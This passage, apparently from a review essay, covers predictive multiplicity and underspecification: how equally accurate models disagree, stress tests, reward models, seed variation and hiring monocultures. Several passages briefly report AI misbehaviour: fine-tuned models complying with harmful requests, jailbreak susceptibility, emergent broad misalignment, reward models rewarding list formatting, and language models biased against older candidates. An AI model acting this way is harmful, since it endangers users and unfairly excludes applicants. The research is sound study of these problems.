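Singh and Castillo apply the measure to any finite set of models and work out how low its average can go. Suppose there are *K* models with an average error rate of *e*. If *r* of them are wrong about a person, *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs disagree about that person. For a given total number of mistakes, disagreement is greatest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over people. When *K* × *e* is a whole number, this gives

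average self-consistency ≥ 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*) × *K* / (*K* − 1).

The four linear classifiers in the 100-person example reach this limit. Their error rate is 25%, each person gets the wrong prediction from exactly one of them, and the average self-consistency is 0.5. In practice, models tend to agree more than this because they make many of the same mistakes.

Neural networks trained with different random seeds often disagree with each other about as often as they are wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* cites a theorem that the two rates are approximately equal if the networks' combined predictions are well calibrated. At an error rate of 10%, two such networks would agree on about 90% of people, while the worst-case agreement for a large set of models is 82%.

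The medical imaging experiments in the same study broadly fit this pattern. The share of images on which 50 networks did not all make the same prediction ranged from 1.2% for a blood cell task with very few errors to 50% for a breast ultrasound task with many more. A larger type of network raised ultrasound accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and the share of images with unanimous predictions by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and the overall level of disagreement barely changed, but 5.2% of the images switched between unanimous and disputed predictions.

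### Why worst-case and average measures can seem to contradict each other

Suppose a deployer has 100 equally accurate models, and each gives an unusual prediction for its own 0.5% of people, with no overlap. Ambiguity is then 50%, because half of all people could point to a good model that would have decided their case differently. But the other 99 models agree on each of those people, so average self-consistency, the rate at which two models picked at random agree, is 99%. Swapping one model for another therefore changes only 1% of predictions.

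Real data can show the same contrast. In Singh and Castillo's study of Catalan prisons, two randomly chosen models gave the same prediction for about 91% of people on average, but about 30% of people received conflicting predictions from the full set of 78 models.

Ambiguity can only rise as researchers add models to a set, so a more thorough search gives a higher figure, as it did for Marx and colleagues. Average self-consistency can rise or fall, depending on which models are in the set and how often each kind appears. A pool produced by ordinary training shows what a deployer is likely to get, while a list of every good model gives equal weight to models that such training would almost never produce.

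The choice of measure can affect which group appears most exposed. Marx and colleagues found much higher ambiguity for African-American than for white defendants in predictions of violent rearrest. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found shifts of at least 20 points in the predicted risk of rearrest for 39% of African-American, 49% of white and 98% of Hispanic defendants. Cooper and colleagues found practically no difference in self-consistency between racial groups in the COMPAS data. These studies also used different models and, for Marx and colleagues, a different outcome, so they do not directly contradict each other. But a deployer cannot assume that a racial gap found in one study will appear in its own system.

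### Forecasts and audits

The recent paper *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* extends these measures from single predictions to forecasts over time. The researchers trained 19 types of neural network on 11 data sets, including electricity demand, exchange rates and the weather. They compared every pair of competing models instead of comparing each one with a baseline. On average, at least one model predicted a rise while another predicted a fall at 80% of the forecast steps. Only 20% of the models opposed the majority at a typical step, so the worst case again looked far more serious than the average.

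Some of the splits were nearly even. For one week of Bitcoin prices, 75 of 173 competing models predicted a rise and 98 a fall. In a forecast of electricity demand in Queensland, 165 of 332 models put the peak that evening and 167 put it the next morning, a difference that would matter for scheduling power stations. Such conflicts may not show up in the average hour-by-hour gap between two forecasts, which the researchers found had little to do with whether the forecasts moved in the same direction or peaked at the same time.

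Other researchers have used measures of conflict to check individual decisions. A deployer can keep a few competing models and calculate the conflict ratio for each new applicant without knowing the outcome. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* argues that this could help providers meet the EU law's requirement to document accuracy for specific persons. But the law also mentions groups of persons, so a provider might argue that accuracy figures for each group are enough.

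In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) score each case and send those with low scores to a human reviewer. To compute the score, they average the probabilities from several competing models and measure how far the result is from one half. They then subtract the average change in the models' predictions under small changes to the input. If the average probability is 0.70 and small changes to the input shift the predictions by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15.

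In tests on language models, using several models instead of one let far fewer wrong predictions through unchecked but moderately increased the number of cases sent for review. No measure of agreement can catch every mistake, because competing models can all be wrong about the same person. In the medical imaging study, all 50 networks gave the same wrong diagnosis for some images.

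## Models that tie on test data and part ways in use

Ambiguity, discrepancy and self-consistency measure how often models make conflicting predictions for people like those in the deployer's records. If the deployer later uses its model on different people or under different conditions, models that made the same predictions on the test data can start to make different ones.

Suppose that in a lender's home city, everyone with a low income has small savings and everyone with a high income has large savings. One model refuses people with low incomes, and another refuses those with small savings. They make the same decision about every borrower in the records, so ambiguity is zero. The lender then opens a branch in a town where many pensioners have low incomes and large savings. The income model refuses these pensioners and the savings model accepts them.

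In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. This is a problem when the models behave differently in use, because the developer has picked one without knowing how it will behave. Unlike predictive multiplicity, underspecification is a weakness of the training procedure, and it can exist even if the models never conflict on the test data.

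A model can also fail because its training data would mislead any well-fitted model. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps using information that was not in the photographs, so the most accurate model for those photographs has to use the ink. Any such model will do worse on photographs without ink, so the developer needs different data, not another equally accurate model. If the procedure is only underspecified, one of the tied models may work well in the new conditions, but the developer cannot tell which one from the ordinary test.

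### Two epidemics that start the same way

The simplest example in the D'Amour study has just two unknown numbers. A standard epidemic model divides a population of *N* people into susceptible (*S*), infected (*I*) and recovered (*R*). If β is the transmission rate and *D* is the average number of days a person stays infectious, then

d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI*/*N*

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI*/*N* − *I*/*D*

d*R*/d*t* = *I*/*D*

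Early in the epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so *S*/*N* is close to one and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D* a day. Early case counts determine this difference but not β and *D* separately. The following two epidemics have the same early growth.

| | Epidemic A | Epidemic B |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate (β) | 0.4 a day | 0.3 a day |
| Days infectious (*D*) | 5 | 10 |
| Early growth (β − 1/*D*) | 0.2 a day | 0.2 a day |
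| Reproduction number (β*D*) | 2 | 3 |
| Infected at the peak | 15% | 30% |
| Infected at some point | 80% | 94% |

The reproduction number, *R*₀ = β*D*, is how many people one infected person would infect if everyone else were susceptible. Infections peak when the susceptible share falls to 1/*R*₀, because each infected person then infects one other on average. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the share infected at that moment:

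peak = 1 − (1 + ln *R*₀) / *R*₀.

In both epidemics, infections at first double about every three and a half days. Both pairs of numbers would fit the early cases equally well, but epidemic B has twice as many people infected at its peak.

D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic from these equations and fitted β and *D* to the early infections. The model had exactly the right form, so any error could not come from choosing the wrong equations. Yet the fitted values depended on the starting guess for *D*, and two fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. More early case counts would not have helped much, but information from another source would have. For example, if doctors know that patients are infectious for five days, a growth rate of 0.2 implies that β is 0.4.

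### Retraining the same model and testing it harder

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in larger models by retraining each model several times, usually changing only the random seed. They checked that the copies tied on the ordinary test, then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to test a required behaviour that ordinary test data do not cover.

A stress test can compare a model's accuracy across groups, such as borrowers under and over 25. It can run the model on data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as loans from another city. It can also change one detail of a case and check whether the prediction responds as it should. For example, the lender might change the day of the week on an application, which should not affect the prediction.

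If all the copies do equally badly on a stress test, the problem is probably structural. If their scores vary, the procedure is underspecified for that behaviour. The researchers also checked whether scores on the ordinary test predicted scores on the stress test. If they did, the copies were not really tied, because the ordinary test could have identified the better ones.

The clearest results came from image recognition. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, meaning they trained it further for a specific task after initial training on other data. The stress tests used digitally damaged versions of the photographs and a separate set, ObjectNet, that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation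 between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | Larger network (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images was only weakly related to accuracy on damaged ones, so picking the copy with the best ordinary score would not have reliably produced a robust one. The large fall in average accuracy is a separate problem that affected every copy.

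The evidence from medical images is more mixed. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease differed only in some random starting weights. Their AUCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on 3,712 ordinary test images. After allowing for the smaller sample, the researchers put the chance of a difference this large at 0.7%. Two of the copies were almost equally well calibrated on four familiar types of camera, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one. A clinic that bought new cameras could therefore get different risk estimates depending on which copy it used.

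Ten copies of a network for skin conditions also varied in accuracy within groups of patients with the same skin type. The variation was hard to explain as sampling noise in only one of the four groups checked, where the *p*-value was 0.03. Four independent checks would produce at least one result that extreme by chance about one time in nine, so D'Amour and colleagues are right to call this finding exploratory.

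Another experiment used the records of 703,782 American veterans to predict acute kidney injury within 48 hours. The researchers trained 15 models, five seeds for each of three types of network. The models scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines how many injuries a model catches with how many of its alarms are correct. Staff usually order the blood test that reveals the injury as part of a morning routine, with extra tests for patients who need closer watching. A model can therefore learn from both the timing of a test and its result, but the timing may mean something different in another hospital.

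The researchers shifted the times of day in the test records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The models' scores fell and differed more from one another. When two models differed only in their random seed, one model's risk estimates changed far more than the other's, and their flipped decisions were mostly at different moments in patients' records. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did equally well on the ordinary test, so the unwanted pattern was not necessary for accuracy.

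D'Amour and colleagues found the same with gender stereotypes in BERT, an early language model from Google. They pretrained BERT five times on a large body of general text, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The stress test measured how much changing a pronoun's gender affected how likely a model was to link it to a profession. The correlation between this effect and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models, and was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

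Simple linear models can have the same problem. Many genetic variants are usually inherited together, so a model can use any one of them to represent the group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure, using different variants to represent the groups. The models' errors were similar for British people in the test data but varied much more for people the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between errors in the two populations was only 0.135. As with Breiman's regression equations, the data allowed many choices of variables, but here the choice also affected how well the model worked for a new population.

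These experiments probably understate the problem, since most of them changed only the seed. Developers make many other choices, such as how to represent the data and how long to train, and ordinary test scores may not show which options are better.

### Reward models that agree until someone uses them

Reward models are a hard case because using them changes the inputs they receive. A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, and measure its accuracy as the share of new pairs it ranks as people did. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. As its scores rise, its answers become less like those used to train and test the reward model.

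Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks and three model sizes. They pretrained five versions of a language model from scratch and fine-tuned each five times. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy at judging summaries of online posts, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. The researchers then used each reward model to choose the best of 16 answers. On both tasks with human preference data, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time.

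Any judge tends to overrate the answers it picks, because its errors affect which ones it picks. Eisenstein and colleagues partly allowed for this by comparing reward models that shared a pretraining run with the model that picked the answers against reward models that did not. The models from other runs rated the chosen answers much lower. When the researchers used one reward model to train a language model to summarise posts, the reward models agreed less and less about the new summaries. Choosing a reward model by accuracy alone would have given a developer little warning of this.

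Equal accuracy can hide differences even if two reward models rank every answer correctly. Suppose one spreads the answers that a language model commonly writes between 0.2 and 0.9, while the other puts them all between 0.89 and 0.90 and reserves low scores for answers the language model almost never writes. The narrow scores give the language model little to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the training time needed for a fixed improvement is at least proportional to

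(average variance of the rewards)^(−1/3),

with other things equal. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. The best reward model also depends on the language model, because another language model may commonly write answers that the same reward model separates well. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, predicts well how they perform when choosing among finished answers. For training by reinforcement learning, its results also point to the importance of whether the reward model and the language model come from the same family.

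Reward models can also inherit different values from the language models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preferences. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one based on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one based on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models, those based on Gemma favoured words about relationships, and those based on Llama favoured words about individual achievement.

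In controlled training, more preference data narrowed this gap, and closing most of it seemed to require about 100,000 comparisons. But the gap remained in a pair of reward models that other researchers had trained with a different method on more than 630,000 comparisons. Unlike a random seed, the choice between Llama and Gemma has a consistent effect that a developer can study in advance, but a developer who compares only accuracy scores can easily overlook it.

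### Language models trained again with new seeds

Recent studies have found similar differences between copies of language models. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recognition system six times on 460 hours of clear recordings, using a different random seed each time. The share of words it got wrong varied across seeds by only 0.04 percentage points on similar recordings, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The seed with the lowest error rate on the similar recordings had the highest on Common Voice.

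The seed also affected the system's accuracy for different groups. For Black speakers in another collection, the error rate varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The usual confidence interval for a single copy was only 1.76 points wide because it accounts for the choice of test recordings but not the choice of seed. A company that trained one copy could therefore report a racial gap that looks precise but would change substantially with a different seed.

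The random seed can affect how severe a failure is, even when every copy of a model fails. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned each of several language models five times on the same data with different seeds and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. Every model became more harmful than its original version. In the most extreme case, the score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. The rise in harmfulness across models resembles a structural failure, and the variation between copies of the same model is underspecification.

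Differences also arise in pretraining. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes three models with 3 billion parameters that differed only in their seed. Their average scores on a range of tasks differed by at most 0.5 points, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that the harmful requests a model refuses depend more on its particular pretraining run than on its training data.

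Such variation also makes it harder to tell whether two training methods are tied. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that for one fine-tuned model, retraining caused about twice as much variation in scores as the choice of 1,000 test questions. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a behavioural measure varied more between runs than between the two training objectives being compared. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows, in simulations of medical imaging, that calling one model better requires more evidence once variation between seeds is included. A claim that one training method is better than another has to account for this variation, but a comparison of two particular models does not, because the deployer will use those exact models.

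### Whether larger models have solved the problem

Larger models agree more on average, but they still differ on some unfamiliar inputs. In the D'Amour study, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of ObjectNet images, while copies of a larger network disagreed on 6% and 25%. The larger network was also far more accurate on damaged images. Its copies varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast. They also shared their first round of training, which may have made them more alike.

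Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word predictions of copies of language models trained with different random seeds. The models had between 14 million and 410 million parameters. At every size, the copies' predictions grew apart early in training as the models learned to use context. Copies of the larger models then became more alike again, while copies of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Copies agreed much more on common words than on rare ones, for which they ended further apart than at the start. Someone using such models on cases with unusual terms might therefore see more disagreement than an average suggests.

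*PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to the same family of models and found that training was generally very consistent across seeds, apart from a few outlying runs. This is good evidence that changing the seed does not usually produce a very different model, though it does not rule out large differences on particular abilities. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that on some tasks, models of the same size fall into two clusters, depending on the seed. If models of a given size do moderately well on average, some may have learned the task while others have not.

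Eisenstein and colleagues compared a reward model's ratings of the answers it chose with the ratings that reward models from other pretraining runs gave the same answers. The gap did not disappear as size increased from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Christian and colleagues found that the difference in values between Llama and Gemma reward models generally grew with size, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. Ginjala and colleagues repeated their experiment with a version of the model four times as large. Across three seeds, the error rate varied by 0.06 points on ordinary recordings and 2.66 points on Common Voice. The Common Voice range is smaller than the original 8.57 points, but the original experiment had six runs, and three runs will usually show a narrower range.

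Making training data more varied may help more than adding more of it. When Ginjala and colleagues increased the training data from 100 to 460 hours of clear recordings, the variation between seeds rose by 37%. Expanding to 960 hours with more difficult recordings reduced the seed's influence on most measures but did not eliminate it. We would expect this if the clear recordings had left the system's behaviour on other speech undetermined, though the researchers could not establish whether quantity or variety mattered more.

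Greater consistency across training seeds is not always an improvement. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines language models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Only two of 12 open models became harmful consistently across seeds, and this consistency was concentrated in the largest models, so retraining those with another seed would be unlikely to fix the problem.

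In these studies, the largest models that researchers pretrained more than once had 3 billion parameters. Today's leading models are much larger, and repeating their training would be very expensive. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether scale has solved the problem or how serious it is in those models.

### Choosing a model by stress test

A stress test can justify choosing one tied model over another if it checks something the deployer needs. The lender could choose between its income and savings models by obtaining a few hundred repayment records from the seaside town and testing both models on them. A hospital could test each copy of a diagnostic network on images from its own cameras. D'Amour and colleagues argue that such choices need not reduce ordinary accuracy, because all the candidates perform about equally well.

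Deployers have to decide what behaviour they require before they can interpret the results. In the kidney experiment, a model that ignored the time of a blood test would be more likely to work in another hospital. But D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that kidney function varies during the day, so the time may also carry medical information. A hospital that never changes its routine might reasonably want the model to use the time.

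Passing one stress test is weak evidence that a model will pass others. D'Amour and colleagues tested 100 versions of BERT on whether one sentence follows from another, using a series of tests with complications such as spelling errors, negation and numerical reasoning. Scores on different tests were usually only weakly correlated. If a deployer has five unrelated requirements and half of all copies meet each one, only about one copy in 32 will meet them all. With ten copies, there is a 73% chance that none will meet all five. The developer may then do better to build a requirement into training, as the researchers did when they removed the time of day from the kidney records.

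The winner's lead may be partly luck, as on an ordinary test, so the deployer should check it on fresh cases. The result applies only to that copy, so a lender that retrains its model every month has to repeat the tests each time, even if it never changes the method.

The main weakness of stress tests is that they can distinguish tied models only on behaviours that someone thought to test. If the lender had not expected to serve pensioners with large savings, it would have had no reason to collect cases like theirs. Researchers have tried to reduce this reliance on foresight. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes a method that compares explanations of the predictions of retrained models. Retrained models that make the same predictions for different reasons may disagree in new conditions. If the models are interpretable, the developer can look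 for such differences by reading them.

An automatic search can also look for inputs on which the models disagree. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), researchers trained language models to write pairs of answers that would make a group of preference models disagree when judging which answer was better. They set a threshold of disagreement that 1% of pairs had exceeded before this training. Afterwards, 11.2% exceeded it. People can then decide which judgement is right for those pairs, without having to guess beforehand where the models will disagree.

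Neither method will find a mistake that all the models share. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to be helpful, several of their reward models gave higher scores to answers written as lists. About half of the resulting answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Scoring answers with all five reward models together did not prevent this, because they all scored lists higher.

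## Whether a decision that hangs on the choice of model wrongs anyone

Even after stress tests, a deployer may still have several models and no reason to prefer any of them. Whichever it picks, some people will lose a loan, a job or their liberty who would have fared better under another. Cleo, for example, repaid her loan. The lender's scoring table would have refused her, while the equally accurate decision tree would have accepted her. If the lender uses the table, she could argue that it wrongs her:

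1. Nothing in her case or in the test results justifies using the table instead of the tree.
2. The choice between them settles whether she gets the loan.
3. Imposing a serious loss on someone without a reason that justifies it wrongs that person.

The argument does not depend on Cleo being a good borrower. Eva defaulted, and only the tree would have refused her, so she could make the same complaint if the lender used the tree. Her complaint seems weaker, which suggests that some of the force of Cleo's comes from the table being wrong about her rather than from the arbitrary choice of model.

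### Why accuracy does not settle the choice

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) defend the first premise in *Model Multiplicity*. They argue that accuracy used to look like a complete justification for choosing a model because people assumed that one model was the most accurate. On that assumption, a lender could tell a rejected applicant that any other model would make more mistakes. If several models tie for most accurate, accuracy explains why the lender ruled out the rest but not why it chose this one.

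Black and colleagues add that, in theory, some equally accurate model would reverse any given person's prediction. This is true if every conceivable model counts, because the lender could add an exception for one applicant to its table and barely change its accuracy. But no lender would have a reason to use such a model, so its existence gives the applicant little reason to complain. The premise is more convincing if it covers only models that someone might reasonably deploy. Marx and colleagues searched for linear models with error within one percentage point of the baseline's, and for 56% of the COMPAS cases, none of these models reversed the prediction.

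People can also complain about the reasons for a decision. The table refuses Cleo because of her low income and her debts of $12,000, so she could qualify by paying off $2,000. A competing model might refuse her for her income alone, which is harder to change. If the lender used that model, she could ask why it didn't choose the table, which would have made it easier for her to qualify.

More accurate models may still disagree on individual cases. Black and colleagues prove that models must converge as they approach the best possible predictor, provided outcomes are more predictable than a coin toss. Real models are far from that point, and Black and colleagues argue that developers often gain accuracy by using more complex models, which are more sensitive to random choices in training. The evidence on this is mixed. In the medical imaging experiments, a larger network was more accurate and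 more consistent on breast ultrasound, but no better on either measure on chest X-rays.

They propose that the developer choose deliberately. They call a selection arbitrary if nobody thought about it, or even knew there was a choice, and random if someone decided to leave it to chance. They say a lender should write down what it requires besides accuracy, and why, and consider only models that meet those requirements. Their example of a "meta-rule" requires accuracy above 95%, features taken only from recent banking activity, and nearly equal true positive rates across demographic groups. American law may also pressure lenders to look for an equally accurate model with smaller gaps between groups.

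More than one model will usually qualify. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a proof that multiplicity is inevitable with finite data, and other work in which extra selection requirements did not eliminate it in deep neural networks. For the last step, Black and colleagues suggest a majority vote of the qualifying models or a random draw, though the people affected may not accept a lottery. A lender that did all this could tell Cleo how it chose its model, but it still could not point to anything about her that explained why the choice went against her.

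### What a single lender owes an applicant

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, reject the third premise for isolated decisions by employers and lenders. They consider what an applicant might mean by calling a decision arbitrary. If she means it was unpredictable, she may have a claim against an employer who announced one set of criteria and used another, but the wrong is then a broken promise. If she means it followed no rule, she is mistaken, because an algorithm applies the same rule to everyone. If she means it was good neither for society nor for her, she assumes the lender has a duty to serve one or the other, and the wrong would be the breach of that duty.

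The remaining possibility is that the lender's method serves its own aims badly. The applicant would then be claiming that the lender has a duty to her to pursue its own profits efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no basis for such a duty. Cleo cannot make even this claim, because the table and the tree serve the lender equally well.

They apply the same reasoning to the principle that like cases should be treated alike. People are alike only relative to some purpose, such as finding borrowers who will repay. A model that accepts one good borrower and refuses another has partly failed at that purpose, so the complaint is again that the lender could have had a better model.

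Black and colleagues object that American credit law seems to guard against arbitrary decisions even when the applicant could go to another lender. Congress wanted the Fair Credit Reporting Act to protect consumers from "inaccurate or arbitrary information", and lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Creel and Hellman reply that explanations have other uses, which include helping to expose racial discrimination, showing people what to improve and letting them correct errors in their records. Black and colleagues also concede that a lender must justify its method, rather than explain a decision, only when someone accuses it of a discriminatory effect. The law therefore gives the third premise only indirect support.

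Creel and Hellman allow exceptions. An employer who rejects someone because of her race wrongs her, even if race predicts performance. Criminal justice is another exception, because the interests at stake create a duty to be accurate. The argument from arbitrariness is therefore more plausible for a defendant whom a court detains based on a risk score than for Cleo.

### Arbitrary cut-offs and equal totals

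Even a deployer that owes people reasons can reply that every cut-off is partly arbitrary. The lender accepts Finn if its threshold is three points and refuses him if it is two, but it has to choose some threshold. Any imperfect rule misjudges some people, and Creel and Hellman agree that misjudging someone once is not unfair to that person.

This reply works best for people who are close to the line under every good model. It is less convincing for the person in Watson-Daniels and colleagues' example, whose estimated risk was 9.3% under one model and 40.0% under another. Moving a cut-off also keeps people in the same order, so everyone the lender refuses has a worse score than everyone it accepts. Changing the model can change that order: Cleo has more points than Gus on the scoring table, but the tree accepts her and refuses him.

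The deployer can also reply that no policy is worse overall, because equally accurate models make the same number of mistakes. If the lender switched to the tree for Cleo's sake, it would refuse Gus, who also repaid and could make the same complaint. The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whom Black and colleagues cite, argues that nobody is entitled to have an employer choose one model over an equally accurate one.

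This is a good answer to someone who claims a right to the loan itself, but not to someone who asks for a reasoned choice, which the lender could make without lending to Cleo. An equal number of mistakes also does not mean that the burden is spread equally. Ten lenders who each refuse one good borrower make ten mistakes, whether they refuse ten different people or the same person ten times.

### One rule across a whole sector

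Creel and Hellman think the second case can be a serious wrong. Someone whom every employer or lender rejects loses access to an important part of life, and they argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification. It has none if the rule does not even serve the firms that use it, and serving them may not be enough to justify it.

In one thought experiment, ten of 1,000 job applicants are well qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, and an equally good model finds all except Alice. Juan never makes a shortlist if every employer uses the first model, but he and Alice both have a chance if some employers use the second.

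Disagreement between models can protect people. Black and colleagues mention a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at the three American credit bureaus. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale took this as a sign of arbitrary scoring, but these differences also mean that a consumer rejected by one lender may be accepted by another that uses a different bureau.

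Firms may not end up with different models, however. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, from conventional ones, which developers make because they are popular or convenient. Firms that each pick their own seed may get different models, but firms that all adopt the same popular model or buy from the same vendor may make much the same decisions.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, including Creel, tested this in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) with the records of pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed, and a model for each position either recommended them or did not. The company reused their game results for up to 330 days, so the same results could count against them at several employers. The data cover about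 4.2 million applications from 2018 to 2022.

If *s*ⱼ is the share of applicants whom position *j* recommends, and decisions at different positions are independent, then

share rejected by all *k* positions = (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) … (1 − *s*ₖ).

On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applicants. If every position had that rate and outcomes were independent across positions, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would receive no recommendation. The actual figure was 10%. For people who applied to exactly ten positions, the same rough calculation predicts about 0.02%, but the actual figure was 4%, or about 21 of only 522 people.

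Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the rate of rejection everywhere matched what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing. Employers therefore had few differences in quality to agree about, whereas the people who played the games may have differed in suitability. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of who would have done the job well.

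In one simulation, 939 of the applicants applied everywhere, and at least 52 of the 495 models recommended each of them. In a more realistic simulation, where applicants did not apply everywhere, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models had been independent.

Using different vendors may not help much if employers turn to language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.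 Employers that each look for the best model may therefore end up with models that make similar errors.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms ranking people independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used the same model, 75% would have got none. Using a mix of models therefore excluded far fewer people than using a single model would, but far more than independent rankings would. The simulation gave every firm the same job description, which probably exaggerates the problem, since real jobs call for different people.

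*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) studied ten open language models before and after post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. The models chose between two invented candidates for vacancies in 76 occupations. A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6% to 17.3%. If each model had been equally likely to favour either candidate, independently of the others, the share would have been about 1%.

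Most of the increase probably reflects agreement about qualifications. After post-training, candidates' skills, past job titles and degrees explained 16.5% of the variation in the models' choices, up from 9.3%. Each excluded candidate lost to only one rival for one vacancy, so the figure does not mean that 17.3% of people would be unable to find work.

The results for age are more troubling. Bone and colleagues changed the graduation year but kept the candidate's other qualifications the same. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones, and post-training had moved eight of the ten models against older people. If employers used these models widely, older applicants could meet the same bias at one firm after another. By Creel and Hellman's standard, the bias could be wrong even at a single firm, because age may be a bad reason rather than just an arbitrary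 one.

Kim and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Peng and Garg that shared models can benefit applicants on average, even if some are rejected everywhere, because about as many people get jobs and those with several offers can choose the one they like best. This average benefit does not help the people with no offers, who are the ones Creel and Hellman worry about.

The sector-wide complaint also differs from Cleo's. She can point to a good model that would have accepted her, but someone whom every good model rejects cannot, so the first two premises do not apply to him. As the models agree more, fewer people can complain that the choice of model decided their case, but more people may face rejection everywhere. Having each firm pick its own model from those that tie would help Juan and Alice, but not an applicant whom all the tied models reject.

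### When a person makes the final decision

The second premise is true if the lender automatically refuses anyone with three or more points. It was nearly true for many pymetrics applicants, because positions attracted about 2,400 applications on average and employers were unlikely to look further at people the model had not recommended. Elsewhere, a judge, caseworker or admissions officer sees the score and then decides, so the choice of model matters only if a different score would have changed their decision.

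*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports a direct test at a selective American university, using the two admissions models that often put the same applicant in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers chose at random which model's score, from one to ten, to show the admissions officers. The officers did not know which model had produced it. For the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, the researchers estimated

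effect = chance of admission with the higher score shown − chance with the lower score shown.

| Applicants | Number | Admitted, higher score shown | Admitted, lower score shown | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | 0.29 |
| Second model gave the higher score | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | 0.56 |
| Both groups together | 14,305 | 4.37% | 3.95% | 0.42 |

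*Differences calculated before rounding.*

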